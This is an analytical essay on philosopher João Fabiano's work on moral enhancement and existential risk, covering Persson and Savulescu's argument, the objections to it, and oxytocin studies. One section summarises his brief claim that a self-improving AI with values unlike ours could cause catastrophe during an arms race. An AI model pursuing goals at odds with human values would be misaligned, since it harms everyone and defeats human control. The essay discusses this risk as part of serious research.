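# João Fabiano on moral enhancement and existential risk

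## Persson and Savulescu's argument and Fabiano's work on it

Moral enhancement is the use of technology, such as a drug, that is reasonably expected to improve people's moral behaviour or motives. João Fabiano, a Brazilian philosopher, thinks humanity has strong reasons to pursue it because people co-operate too poorly to live safely with the technologies they now have. He also thinks a change deep enough to help could itself cause a catastrophe, so he wants a theory of the virtues to guide any attempt.

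Fabiano took his first two degrees at the University of São Paulo. His master's dissertation there, *Melhoramento humano* (2014), already dealt with human enhancement and existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss. According to his curriculum vitae, he was a researcher in 2012 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. From 2012 to 2014 he directed the Institute of Ethics, Rationality and Future of Humanity, a Brazilian organisation he had co-founded.

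He then moved to Oxford for a doctorate, which he finished in 2018 with the thesis *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*. Julian Savulescu supervised him throughout, and the thesis starts from Savulescu's argument. The examiners were Allen Buchanan, who doubts that humanity needs moral enhancement, and Thomas Douglas, who wrote one of the two papers that opened the debate in 2008. After Oxford, Fabiano spent a year at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, then returned to São Paulo as a postdoctoral fellow. His FAPESP grant there, *Moral enhancement, moral status, complexity and virtue theory*, ran from 2020 to the end of 2022. He has also held visiting fellowships at Harvard.

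Much of Fabiano's later work turns chapters of the thesis into articles. *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* (2020) covers unexpected effects, *Virtue theory for moral enhancement* (2021) covers the proposed safeguard, and *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests* covers the prospect of enhanced beings with a higher moral status than ours. His last known paper, *Should Weaponised Moral Enhancement Replace Lethal Aggression in War?* (2023), moves further from the thesis. It argues that armies could use moral enhancement on enemy soldiers without clearly breaking the laws of war, but that a soldier might still reasonably prefer death because the treatment could damage personal identity.

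### The argument for a duty to enhance

Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson made their case in a 2008 paper on the dangers of making people cleverer without also making them morally better, and in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that our ancestors lived in small groups, so natural selection favoured traits that make such groups work: generosity, altruism, a sense of fairness and a wish to punish cheats. Nothing comparable prepared people to co-operate in groups of millions across countries and ethnicities. Persson has since added that common-sense morality becomes much more demanding once people revise it for societies whose technology can affect life worldwide for centuries. In the 2023 paper, Fabiano gives the example of COVID-19, when scientists quickly produced an extremely effective vaccine but the co-ordination needed to distribute it lagged far behind.

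The next premise is that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car in a crowded place could kill dozens of people within minutes, while few people could save that many in the same time. John Harris, a British bioethicist and the most persistent critic of the project, answers with counterexamples, such as making a large gift to charity or stopping a terrorist from blowing up a plane. Fabiano doubts that trading examples can settle a claim about what is easier in general. He points to Persson and Savulescu's broader argument that intelligent life is so complex and improbable that there are more ways to destroy it than to improve it. But that argument relies on the number of ways to do harm, and a way of doing harm is dangerous only if somebody has the means to carry it out.

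Persson and Savulescu think more and more people will have the means to destroy the world. Nuclear weapons gave a few states that power, and biological weapons could give similar power to many more people. They call the worst outcome ultimate harm, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They think it would be so bad that even a small rise in its probability outweighs the gains from further science, so scientific progress without moral enhancement does more harm than good. They conclude that humanity has a duty to develop moral enhancement if it could work, but they do not claim that it will.

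In 2008 they went further and argued that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory for everyone. The Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* quotes their view that it should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, say that Persson and Savulescu's later writings neither advocate nor oppose compulsion. Rakić and Ćirković themselves defend voluntary enhancement. They argue that freedom is part of what makes us human, so a state that imposed moral enhancement would already be doing some of the damage it meant to prevent.

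### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the argument about spreading power easier to judge. Suppose N people can cause ultimate harm, and each has the same independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that one person does not is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, so the total yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Let p start at one in a billion.

| Illustrative case | Total risk per year |
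|---|---|
| 1 million capable people | about 0.1% |
| 100 million capable people | about 9.5% |
| 100 million, with everyone's chance halved | about 4.9% |
| 100 million, with 90% of them made harmless | about 1% |
| 100 million, with 99% made harmless, but the other 1% carried nine-tenths of the original risk | about 8.6% |

The risk grows almost a hundredfold from the first row to the second only because more people have the means, even though nobody's character gets worse. A risk of 1% a year isn't safe either, since at a constant rate it compounds to about 63% over a century.

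The last row drops the assumption that everyone is equally dangerous, which is surely false. This case is the most difficult for moral enhancement, because a programme could improve almost everybody and barely reduce the total risk if it missed the few most dangerous people. That is the best reason for Persson and Savulescu's interest in compulsion, since volunteers for a morality drug would probably pose little danger anyway. But compulsion may not solve the problem either, because someone who can hide a laboratory from the police can probably avoid taking the drug.

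The formula also covers only half of what worries Persson and Savulescu, namely catastrophes caused by one person or a small group. Climate change and arms races result from the ordinary conduct of millions of people and their governments. The average does matter there, and a modest shift in how much people care about outsiders might change what governments can agree to. The two kinds of threat are connected, since Fabiano notes that keeping destructive power from every dangerous person itself requires large-scale co-operation.

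### Five classes of objection

For the thesis, Fabiano reviewed more than 100 articles on moral enhancement, most of them in 2015. He sorted the criticisms into five classes: that moral enhancement is infeasible, that it would not be a real improvement, that it threatens freedom, that the reasons for it are flawed, and that it would not have the social effects its advocates want.

Most doubts about feasibility concern precision. Sarah Chan and Harris point out that a drug against aggression would also weaken the anger at injustice that drives protests and strikes, and that a drug for empathy might only strengthen feelings for people we already favour. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks normal morality balances reason against emotion, and that pills or injections would probably upset the balance. Persson and Savulescu can reply that the duty they propose is conditional, and Douglas adds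 that moral enhancement breaks no known law of nature. In laboratory experiments that Fabiano cites, people with raised serotonin co-operated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a co-operative partner. People with lowered serotonin took too much from a shared pool of resources. Fabiano reads these results as weak evidence that moral enhancement can succeed and as stronger evidence that attempts at it will change people somehow. That seems right, so even people who doubt that moral enhancement can succeed have reason to worry about attempts at it.

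Douglas's best-known example concerns whether such a change could count as a moral improvement. A judge in a multi-ethnic part of the United States notices that he feels an aversion to African-Americans and thinks the feeling is wrong. He takes a drug that weakens it without directly affecting his beliefs or reasoning. Douglas says that the judge's motives improve. Harris disagrees because he thinks that racial bias rests on mistaken beliefs and that true moral enhancement must include an understanding of right and wrong. Fabiano replies that Harris has to assume that emotions hardly affect moral conduct, which is a bolder claim than Douglas's assumption that changing emotions can change it. This reply is too quick, because Harris could accept that the drug makes the judge fairer and still deny that fairer conduct without understanding is moral improvement. The philosopher David Wasserman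 gives a better answer. He observes that a judge without the aversion may come to see people differently and so gain the understanding that Harris asks for.

Some critics add that taking a pill is too easy, and that moral worth takes effort. Douglas answers that effort earns no credit when an easier way to achieve the same end is available. Fabiano points out that, if Douglas is right, inventing an easier way would take credit away from everyone still using the harder one, which would be a reason not to invent it. But he thinks better behaviour could outweigh that loss.

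Harris's objection from freedom is the most famous in the debate. He argues that if a treatment leaves people unable to do wrong, their good conduct is no longer a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Savulescu and Persson answer with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with causes determining our actions, one more cause doesn't threaten it. If it isn't, either we already lack freedom or we have a kind that no cause, including a drug, can affect. Harris has a good reply, which is that freedom might be compatible with some causes of action but not others, and he objects to this particular kind.

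Other replies to the objection about freedom are stronger. David DeGrazia, an American philosopher, sets out the conditions for a free action and finds no reason why an enhanced person would fail to meet them. Douglas argues that enhancement can even increase freedom, by helping people resist social pressure and act on what they really think is right. Several of Harris's opponents accept that enhancement may reduce freedom but deny that freedom always comes first, since nobody objects to restraining a murderer. Fabiano concludes that the danger to freedom is not substantial. That is easy to accept for Douglas's judge, who chose his own drug. It is harder to accept for a compulsory programme, and harder still for the "god machine" that Savulescu and Persson imagined in 2012, a device that removes the wish to do wrong as soon as it forms. Rakić and Ćirković call it a police machine. The only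 strong defence of proposals like these is that preventing ultimate harm is worth the loss of freedom.

Harris also argues that cognitive enhancement, technology that makes people think better, would speed up science and so help against almost any catastrophe, while moral enhancement would help only against deliberate ones. But moral enhancement could also help with failures to co-operate over climate change, which are not deliberate attempts at catastrophe. Elizabeth Fenton, another critic, stresses how much people living with disease and poverty stand to gain from science. Persson and Savulescu respond by appealing to the size of ultimate harm. Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that present morality may be unfit for modern dangers but think that ordinary moral progress can deal with this.

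Fabiano considers the remaining class of objections, on social effects, the strongest. These objections hold that the problems lie between groups and inside institutions, while a drug works on individuals. Many people already oppose nuclear weapons, for example, with no effect on disarmament. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, notes that from a certain perspective a suicide bombing is an act of extreme altruism. Wasserman adds that societies rely on surgeons, police officers and spies whose detachment or suspicion would look like a moral failing elsewhere, so treating everyone could leave vital jobs unfilled. Fabiano's own warnings about paradoxical effects on groups build on these objections.

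### Deep moral enhancement

Fabiano is concerned with the risks of what he calls deep moral enhancement, and does not think that every moral enhancement carries serious risks. An intervention can qualify as deep under either of two definitions. On the individual definition, it uses technology to significantly change someone's general and stable traits, such as empathy or co-operativeness. On the societal definition, it uses technology to shift the normal human variation in those traits, even if each person changes only a little. In both cases the intervention must aim at the traits directly, and its main expected result must be better moral behaviour or motives. The result need only be expected because, if only actual improvements counted, deep moral enhancement would be safe almost by definition.

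A drug that removed the judge's bias from everything he did would be a deep enhancement, but one that removed it only in racially sensitive trials would not, since his character would otherwise stay the same. A drug that slightly reduced people's favouritism towards their own group would also be deep if a large share of humanity took it. The definition excludes a memory drug that happened to improve moral decisions, as well as changes to people's surroundings that don't change their traits. Fabiano also excludes most moral education because it rarely changes stable traits, though he admits that a radical enough education might.

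Fabiano thinks that only deep moral enhancement could do what Persson and Savulescu want. To make an arms race less likely, or to get billions of people to look after a shared climate, a treatment would have to reach much of society and change how people co-operate in all their dealings. It would also have to achieve more than education does, or there would be little point in developing it. This is convincing for problems that arise from how whole populations behave, but less so for the lone attacker. A narrow treatment for the few thousand people who handle dangerous pathogens or nuclear weapons would make them unwilling to misuse those things without changing the rest of their character. Such a treatment would meet neither definition, but by the arithmetic above it could remove more risk than a mild drug for everyone.

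## Whether extreme risks, including AI, call for more than ordinary moral progress

Anyone who thinks deep moral enhancement is dangerous needs a strong reason to want it. Fabiano's reason is what he calls extreme risks, which are risks of global catastrophe, human extinction or a comparable loss of value. He argues that these risks matter more than almost anything else, that reducing them takes more co-operation than people have ever achieved, and that education and better institutions may not produce it. Buchanan and Powell dispute the last claim.

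### The weight of the future

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived on Earth over the next billion years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimates that 10^16 people could yet live if technology stopped advancing, and 10^52 if humanity settled other planets. Fabiano concludes that the far future should weigh heavily in any judgement about a powerful new technology.

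He adds that a reasonable discount on future lives would change nothing, since only a huge one could make 10^16 lives count for less than the 10^8 people alive now. But about 8 × 10^9 people are alive now. Spread evenly over a billion years, 10^16 lives come to 10^7 a year, and at a constant yearly discount rate r their total weight is roughly 10^7/r. At 1% that is 10^9 lives, which is more than his figure for the present population but less than the actual one. On the lower estimate of future lives, the future outweighs the present only if r is below about 0.125%. The argument therefore fails for anyone who applies an ordinary economic discount rate to lives, though it stands for the many philosophers who think a life counts for no less because it comes later.

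Fabiano argues that extreme risks would deserve priority even if we ignored future people, because the death of everyone now alive would still be one of the greatest possible harms. He also thinks people neglect such risks because their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a study he cites by Carson and Mitchell (1993), participants would pay only four times as much to prevent 600 times as many deaths from chlorinated drinking water.

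### Which risks need global co-operation

Fabiano's list of risks follows *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The middle column below gives the remedies Fabiano stresses. The last column considers whether one country or a few could make those remedies work without the rest, a test he doesn't apply.

| Risk | Main remedy | Could a few countries do it? |
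|---|---|---|
| Volcanic super-eruption | Larger world grain reserves | Partly, by storing their own grain |
| Asteroid impact | Mapping asteroids wider than 1 km | Yes |
| Climate change | Enforceable limits on emissions | No |
| Pandemics | A joint response to outbreaks | Partly, by developing vaccines |
| Artificial intelligence | An agreement to put safety first | Only if nobody else can build it |
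| Nuclear war and terrorism | Disarmament and controls on proliferation | No |
| Engineered diseases | Biosecurity rules enforced everywhere | No |

Fabiano treats even natural disasters as partly problems of co-operation. Nobody can stop a super-eruption, but its worst effect would be a few years of failed harvests, and enough stored grain would prevent most of the starvation. But somebody has to pay for the grain to guard against an event that happens about once every 50,000 years. He describes reducing extreme risks as a public good whose benefits nobody sees, because a government that succeeds can't point to the catastrophe it prevented. Each government may also hope that nobody will notice if it contributes nothing.

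This explains well why the world spends too little on prevention, but it doesn't show that people's moral traits are the obstacle. Smallpox, which Fabiano cites for its more than 500 million deaths, is an awkward example for him because a World Health Organization campaign with American and Soviet support wiped it out by 1980, during the Cold War and without moral enhancement. Climate change supports his case better, since it has attracted more attention than any other risk on the list and there is still no enforceable global plan. But vaccination was cheap and replacing fossil fuels is expensive, so people with the same morals could succeed at one and fail at the other.

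### The right order for new technologies

Bostrom's strategy against extreme risks is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive matters more than the overall pace of progress. The aim, for example, is for humanity to have a vaccine before anyone can make the virus.

Fabiano objects that parochialism, the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders, makes such co-ordination impossible at present. Whoever first develops a powerful and harmful technology gains an immense advantage, as the Western democracies did with nuclear weapons, so every group has a reason to break an agreement to wait. A single advanced state could then defeat the strategy because "it requires full compliance". Fabiano also uses the strategy's reasoning to argue that deep moral enhancement should take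 precedence. If the order in which technologies are developed matters, those that help people co-operate should come before any that let one group kill a large share of humanity.

But moral enhancement has a compliance problem too. A state that refused the treatment would keep its weapons and its hostility while its neighbours became more trusting. Elsewhere in the thesis, Fabiano credits Masahiro Morioka and John Shook with the worry that morally enhanced people would be easier to dominate. A government that shared this worry would not want to treat its own population first. Fabiano also grants that moral enhancement could be sufficient by itself only if everyone took their pills.

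Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, describes a related "bootstrapping" problem. If people are too morally weak to handle the technologies they already have, there's little reason to trust them with a technology that changes motives, and an authoritarian government would find it easier to make its subjects docile than to make them good. Sparrow thinks that only a country with strong institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights could use moral enhancement safely, and that it probably wouldn't need to. That last claim goes too far, because a well-governed country can still face a badly governed one with nuclear weapons, but the point about trust is much harder to answer.

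Fabiano's best reply would be that partial compliance still helps. If half the world's governments became more willing to pay for common safety, they could contain the others more easily. But partial compliance helps Bostrom's strategy too. A five-year delay to a dangerous technology gives everyone five more years to prepare, and any country can speed up its vaccine research without asking permission. So the demand for full compliance can't be a reason to prefer moral enhancement. Better co-operation would still make many other protections easier, which is a reason to want it early. On Fabiano's own account, though, deep moral enhancement is also a source of extreme risk, so under Bostrom's strategy it would count as a dangerous technology until somebody had made it safe.

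### Fabiano on artificial intelligence

Fabiano discusses artificial intelligence in one paragraph of the thesis and one paragraph of the article on Buchanan and Powell that he drew from the same chapter in 2020. In both, he says that long-standing trends point to human-level AI eventually, and that such an AI could improve its own intelligence far beyond ours. Humans control their environment and other animals because they are more intelligent, so he expects grave danger from much more intelligent agents "who may not share our values". He says countries are already in an arms race to build this technology first and could overlook safety unless an international agreement gives it priority.

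The two versions differ in small ways. The thesis says there is "a reasonable argument" that AI will improve itself recursively, while the article calls this likely. The expected result is global catastrophes, "to say the least", in the thesis and a risk of extinction in the article. The article also omits the last sentence of the thesis version, which says that any safety framework, such as giving an AI human morality, would need global co-operation to be adopted effectively.

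Bostrom and others had already made this argument at length. Fabiano summarises it without presenting it as his own, and adds only the link to moral enhancement. The link is plausible for the arms race, since governments that trusted each other more might agree to go slower. It is weaker for the problem of values. Even perfectly co-operative people could build a dangerous AI if they didn't know how to give it the values they intended, so moral enhancement could at best allow more time for the technical work.

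### Whether moral enhancement would come too late

Part of the case for moral enhancement is that moral education and social reform alone are unlikely to change people's motives quickly enough, as Persson and Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future*. Fabiano agrees that traditional means may not be fast, widespread or radical enough. But Sparrow, in a review of the same book, says of moral enhancement that "we are unlikely to develop it within the time available to us", and he thinks the underlying problems are political anyway.

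Fabiano replies that critics rarely justify their doubts about the technology, and that we can't assess its dangers if we assume it will never arrive. That is a fair defence of writing a thesis about the risks, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, because a feasible technology can still arrive too late. Deep moral enhancement would be unusually slow to test, since its most important effects would appear in the behaviour of whole societies over many years, and the caution Fabiano recommends would slow it further. Sparrow's objection is therefore strongest against using moral enhancement to control AI, which could become dangerous long before anyone had finished testing such a treatment. The objection is weaker for climate change and nuclear weapons, which may still be dangerous in a century.

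### Buchanan and Powell's case for ordinary progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell agree that humanity urgently needs a better moral character, but they don't think biomedical moral enhancement is "likely to be a very effective and plausible means" of getting one. They have more confidence in traditional moral progress, which they think can include other kinds of enhancement. They don't object to human enhancement in general, and both have defended cognitive enhancement.

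They argue that advocates of moral enhancement and conservatives who expect little from human nature both wrongly assume that natural selection left people with a morality too rigid to extend far beyond their own group. Conservatives conclude that ambitious reform will fail, while the advocates conclude that it needs drugs. Neither conclusion follows if morality is flexible.

Buchanan and Powell have strong historical evidence that human morality is flexible. Abolitionists fought for people of other races, often on other continents, against powerful economic interests, and they won. Wars between groups have become less common. On the standard evolutionary account this widening of concern should not have happened, because groups that were generous to everyone would have lost out to groups that were generous only to their own members. Buchanan and Powell call this the inclusivist anomaly, and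 they explain it by arguing that human morality evolved to respond to conditions. Hostility to outsiders is useful when war, scarcity or infectious disease threatens, but when life is safe people gain more by co-operating with them. If that is right, making people safer, healthier and richer should also widen their moral concern, and governments have some idea how to do those things. A moral enhancement drug has no comparable record, since nobody has developed one, and it carries serious risks. Buchanan and Powell therefore place the burden of proof on its advocates.

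To support this, Buchanan and Powell argue that a trait's present properties "screen off" its evolutionary history. Evolutionary history can explain why a four-chambered heart helped our ancestors, but a surgeon needs to know how the heart works now. Likewise, whether education can change people's morality depends on their present psychology, however they came to have it.

### How well Fabiano's replies work

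Fabiano answers that an advocate of moral enhancement doesn't have to think morality is rigid. It is enough that some traits are so hard to change through culture that technological help is worth having. He also argues that early humans had reasons to trade and find mates outside their group, so evolution may have equipped people for basic respect towards outsiders but not for the much greater co-operation needed to deal with extreme risks. This is his best general reply, since the abolition of slavery doesn't show that people can keep a global agreement that requires sacrifice for centuries. However, the reply leaves open whether a drug could get them to do so.

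He also thinks Buchanan and Powell ignore the harm involved in past moral progress. By his figure, the American Civil War killed 3% of the population, and he suggests that a technology that helped slavery's defenders see slaves as their equals could have prevented the war. But slave owners had strong reasons to refuse such a treatment, and trying to force it on them might have started the war anyway. Some countries also abolished slavery without a civil war. Britain did so in most of its empire by an act of 1833, and Brazil did so by law in 1888.

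On the decline of war, Fabiano cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who argues that states have become more inclined to fight and do so less often only because they are now, on average, further apart. Fabiano compares them to prisoners, who may commit less violence than people in a rough neighbourhood without being more peaceful. He also cites Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb's statistical analysis (2016). Deaths in war follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for much of the total, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. If, for example, wars on the scale of the Second World War arrived at random about once a century, the chance of going 80 years without one would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%, even if nobody had become more peaceful. These arguments seriously weaken one of Buchanan and Powell's main examples of moral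 progress, though they don't establish that people have made none.

Buchanan and Powell credit much of the decline to the spread of liberal democracy. Fabiano replies that one rogue state with a sufficiently destructive technology is enough to keep the risk high, and that spreading democracy is expensive. The Iraq War cost over a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people. He finds it hard to imagine that a treatment to reduce aggression against outsiders in one rogue state would have cost more.

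The comparison is unfair because it sets the full cost of a real failure against the imagined cost of a success. If a research programme cost $50 billion and had a 5% chance of producing a working treatment, the cost per expected success would be a trillion dollars before delivery. Somebody would then have to deliver the treatment, and a government that defies weapons inspectors won't let foreigners drug its army. If delivery required an invasion, the total would include the cost of a war as well as the drug. The Iraq War is also unrepresentative of ordinary moral progress, since countries such as Spain and South Korea became democracies without a foreign invasion to impose democracy.

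Fabiano's reply to the argument about evolutionary history contains a plain mistake. He takes "screening off" to mean removing possibilities, in the way that a clinic screens out patients and has fewer left at the end. From this he infers that a trait's present state must allow fewer possibilities than its history does. In probability theory the phrase means something else. C screens off B from A when

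P(A | B, C) = P(A | C),

that is, when B tells us nothing more about A once we know C. If a doctor knows which versions of a gene both parents carry, the grandparents' versions add nothing to a forecast of what the child will inherit. The equation leaves open how many outcomes are possible. For Buchanan and Powell, A is whether culture can change a trait, B is the trait's evolutionary history and C is its present state. They don't need traits that evolution could not have produced. Nobody evolved to read, yet an evolved brain can learn it.

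His example of the dormant pathogen is much better. Suppose a feature of the immune system causes allergies. If it evolved as a defence against poisonous animals that have since died out, we can probably switch it off safely. If it evolved against a lethal pathogen that is now dormant, switching it off could be disastrous when the pathogen returns. A complete description of the body wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the danger lies outside it. Here A is the long-term result of removing the feature, and the history B contains information about the environment that is missing from C, so P(A | B, C) and P(A | C) can differ. Buchanan and Powell could add the state of the whole environment to C, but nobody has that much information. Fabiano is therefore right that history can matter for changes with effects over generations. Yet the example does little to support moral enhancement. If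 suspicion of strangers once protected people from a danger that may return, we have a reason to be wary of a drug that removes it. Culture could presumably bring the suspicion back more easily.

Finally, Fabiano argues that ordinary moral progress has always involved biological change. Human evolution has continued and even accelerated since the Pleistocene, partly through people's choice of mates, and may have altered genes connected with social behaviour. On this view, rejecting technology leaves the biology of morality to sexual selection. This could be true over thousands of years, but the campaign against slavery won most of its victories within about a century, too short a time for genetic change to explain much of its success.

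Fabiano claims only to have shown that Buchanan and Powell's strong preference for traditional moral progress requires more certainty than anyone has, not to have refuted them. He argues that until someone knows a sure solution, humanity should pursue traditional moral progress and moral enhancement together. Buchanan and Powell could accept much of this, since they don't rule out moral enhancement, but they and Fabiano still disagree about how much effort each approach deserves. When extinction is at stake, even a small chance of success can justify some research into moral enhancement, but it can't justify equal effort, and Fabiano doesn't estimate how likely moral enhancement is to work. Buchanan commented on drafts of the article, but neither he nor Powell seems to have replied in print.

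## How moral enhancement could itself cause a catastrophe

Nicholas Agar thinks pills would upset the balance between reason and emotion that he calls moral normalcy. He admits that this condition is far from perfect, but he thinks we should be slow to leave it because people develop and test their ideas of what is good while in it.

Fabiano strengthens the claim by adding many more parts to the balance, so even some changes Agar would consider safe could go badly wrong. He compares them to wireheading, the use of a brain implant to produce pleasure directly. Pleasure is good, but in a medical case from 1986, a patient who could control such an implant stimulated herself compulsively and lost interest in everything else. Fabiano fears that a drug that increased altruism or co-operation without regard to anything else could do similar harm.

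### Complexity and fragility

Fabiano claims that moral traits are more complex than most other targets of enhancement, such as memory or mood. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest possible description, and he expects moral traits to need a long one because of how they arose. Natural selection builds new traits out of old ones. Accidents also decided which early populations survived, and with them which ways of thinking about right and wrong. Human history then added more accidents. Fabiano suggests that if our ancestors had lived in less isolated groups, we might now find it harder to ignore suffering in distant countries. Moral traits are also hard to study by introspection, because people feel their desires without knowing which are ends and which are only means that evolution gave them.

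To connect complexity with fragility, Fabiano imagines a dog that steals a book and a wedding ring and buries both. Weeks later the book is chewed, stained and wet, but the ring only needs a wash. Fragile things keep the marks of accidents, and he thinks moral traits are fragile like the book. The blood's ability to carry oxygen is like the ring, and athletes can already improve it with the drug EPO.

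The oxygen example is poor. The sickle-cell variant of haemoglobin spread because it protects carriers against malaria, and the peoples of Tibet and the Andes adapted to thin air in different ways. Local history has therefore shaped oxygen transport a good deal, and EPO still works. Fabiano cites marriage customs, which range from monogamy to polyandry, to show that morality varies more than the body does. But those customs are norms, and he defines moral traits as stable dispositions. People with the same dispositions could live under any of these customs.

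The fragility claim is comparative. Let D(M, A) be the distance between the actual outcome of making modification M to trait A and the outcome people could reasonably have expected. Trait A is more fragile than trait B under M if

D(M, A) > D(M, B).

Fabiano claims that this distance is larger, on average, for deep changes to moral traits than for changes to physical traits and most cognitive ones. Side effects that everyone foresees don't count. More knowledge can reduce fragility, but only if it is knowledge of what will go wrong. Parents who give a porcelain dish to a hyperactive toddler know that it may break, but knowing this doesn't tell them how to prevent it.

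The definition is clear, but Fabiano offers no way to measure D, or to decide when a change to empathy is the same modification as a change to memory. D also doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so a drug that worked far better than expected would count as evidence of fragility. Fabiano concludes that a substantial change would probably do more harm than good, but this also requires assuming that most surprises are bad. He does say that breaking something takes less knowledge than fixing it, which is plausible, but this applies to almost any complicated system, not just moral traits.

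### Co-operation within groups and between them

His main example is co-operation, the trait that Persson and Savulescu most want to improve. In *Less cooperation, please* (2015), Fabiano objected that climate change and nuclear disarmament are problems between large groups, while most research on co-operation is about individuals. If a drug made people co-operate more within their own groups, they might also become more parochial, and countries would find it harder to agree. In the thesis he says that a large enough fall in co-operation between groups could lead to wars and a breakdown of international relations.

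Part of Fabiano's evidence is that groups whose members co-operate most with one another tend to co-operate least with outsiders. He adds that competition with another group makes people contribute more to their own. But this second finding suggests that conflict with outsiders may cause solidarity within a group, rather than the other way round. If so, a drug that increased solidarity would not necessarily cause conflict.

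He also relies on a model by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who used estimates of group size and food-sharing in the Palaeolithic to study how co-operation among unrelated people evolved. Fabiano reports that groups that were only co-operative or only parochial lost out to other groups, while the groups that did well contained people who co-operated with one another and would sacrifice themselves in fights against outsiders. He infers that the brain networks behind the two traits are strongly interconnected. This doesn't follow, because traits that evolved together can still be changed separately. Carnivores, for example, evolved sharp teeth together with short guts, but a vet can pull a tooth without changing the gut.

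Fabiano argues that even a drug aimed at parochialism itself might just make people selfish. Citing the psychologist Hillie Aaldering, he says that people low in parochialism are mostly individualists, who ignore group membership because they care only about their own payoff, while people who co-operate equally with everyone are rare. The warning is reasonable, but we can't infer from a correlation across people what would happen if one person became less parochial. A few people do co-operate without being parochial, so human biology evidently allows the combination.

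### What the oxytocin experiments found

Experiments with a real drug are more direct evidence. Fabiano's example is oxytocin, a hormone involved in reproduction and bonding. He says it makes people more generous but also more ethnocentric. He relies mainly on the psychologist Carsten De Dreu, whose participants took oxytocin or a placebo through the nose and then played games for money. In three of these experiments, summarised in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, people on oxytocin showed more trust and goodwill towards their own group, but no more hatred or distrust of the other group.

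De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues later ran a double-blind experiment with men, reported in *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (2012). They varied how much a player and his teammates stood to lose if the other group refused to co-operate. Oxytocin made men refuse to co-operate with the rival group when their own teammates were vulnerable. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (2019), Zhang, Gross and colleagues had 480 men play a contest between attackers and defenders. Attackers on oxytocin contributed less to the attack but co-ordinated better. This fits Fabiano's broader worry quite well, because better teamwork can make a group more dangerous even if its members are no keener to fight.

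Other results are more favourable to oxytocin. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* reports that oxytocin increased liking for members of another group, and co-operation with them, after they had given positive feedback. The paper attributes the contrast with De Dreu's results to his use of competition, which draws attention to negative information about the other group. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* likewise reports hostility to outsiders in experiments without a prosocial framing. An oxytocin programme might therefore be harmless in friendly conditions but harmful during an arms race, when Persson and Savulescu would most want it to work.

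The best-known finding in the wider oxytocin literature, by Kosfeld and colleagues, was that oxytocin makes people trust strangers with more money. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review counted six studies that had failed to replicate it. The senior author of the original study then joined a large preregistered replication, and in 2020 that team withdrew its support for the general claim. These failures concern trust, so they don't refute De Dreu's results on parochialism, but they are a reason for caution about similar experiments. *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* also describes wider doubts about research practices in the field.

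So the evidence that oxytocin strengthens favouritism is moderate, and the evidence that it creates general hostility is weak. But Fabiano doesn't need hostility. *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* uses α_I for the weight a person gives to the interests of their own group and α_O for the weight they give to outsiders, and concludes that oxytocin raises α_I and leaves α_O alone. Suppose a policy would bring someone's group a benefit b and cost outsiders h, and the person supports it if

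α_I × b > α_O × h.

Let b be 10, h be 30 and α_O be 0.2. When α_I is 0.5, the person weighs the group's gain at 5 and the outsiders' loss at 6, and so rejects the policy. If a drug raises α_I to 0.7, the weighted gain rises to 7 and the person supports the policy. Outsiders then lose three times what the group gains, even though hostility toward them hasn't increased. The choice therefore depends on the ratio of α_O to α_I. A drug that raised both in proportion would leave this choice unchanged, while one that raised α_O proportionally more would have the effect Persson and Savulescu hope for.

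### Private altruism and public problems

John Harris objects that private altruism can't solve political problems. He says that global poverty needs action by states and international bodies, and that no amount of individual kindness can provide health care "free at the point of need". Fabiano agrees that changing individuals may not be enough. But he thinks critics like Harris haven't challenged the natural assumption that kinder individuals would at least help, and he offers the co-operation case as a reason to doubt it.

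The two objections are less compatible than he suggests. If institutions determine what governments do, whatever their citizens are like, a drug that changed the citizens would do little good or harm. Fabiano's catastrophe is possible only if changes in ordinary people's traits affect how their countries behave, and Persson and Savulescu's hopes depend on the same thing. Handfield, Huang and Simpson are also cautious about using drugs to improve co-operation. In *Climate Change, Cooperation, and Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), they looked at what is known about the causes of human co-operation and identified several significant obstacles.

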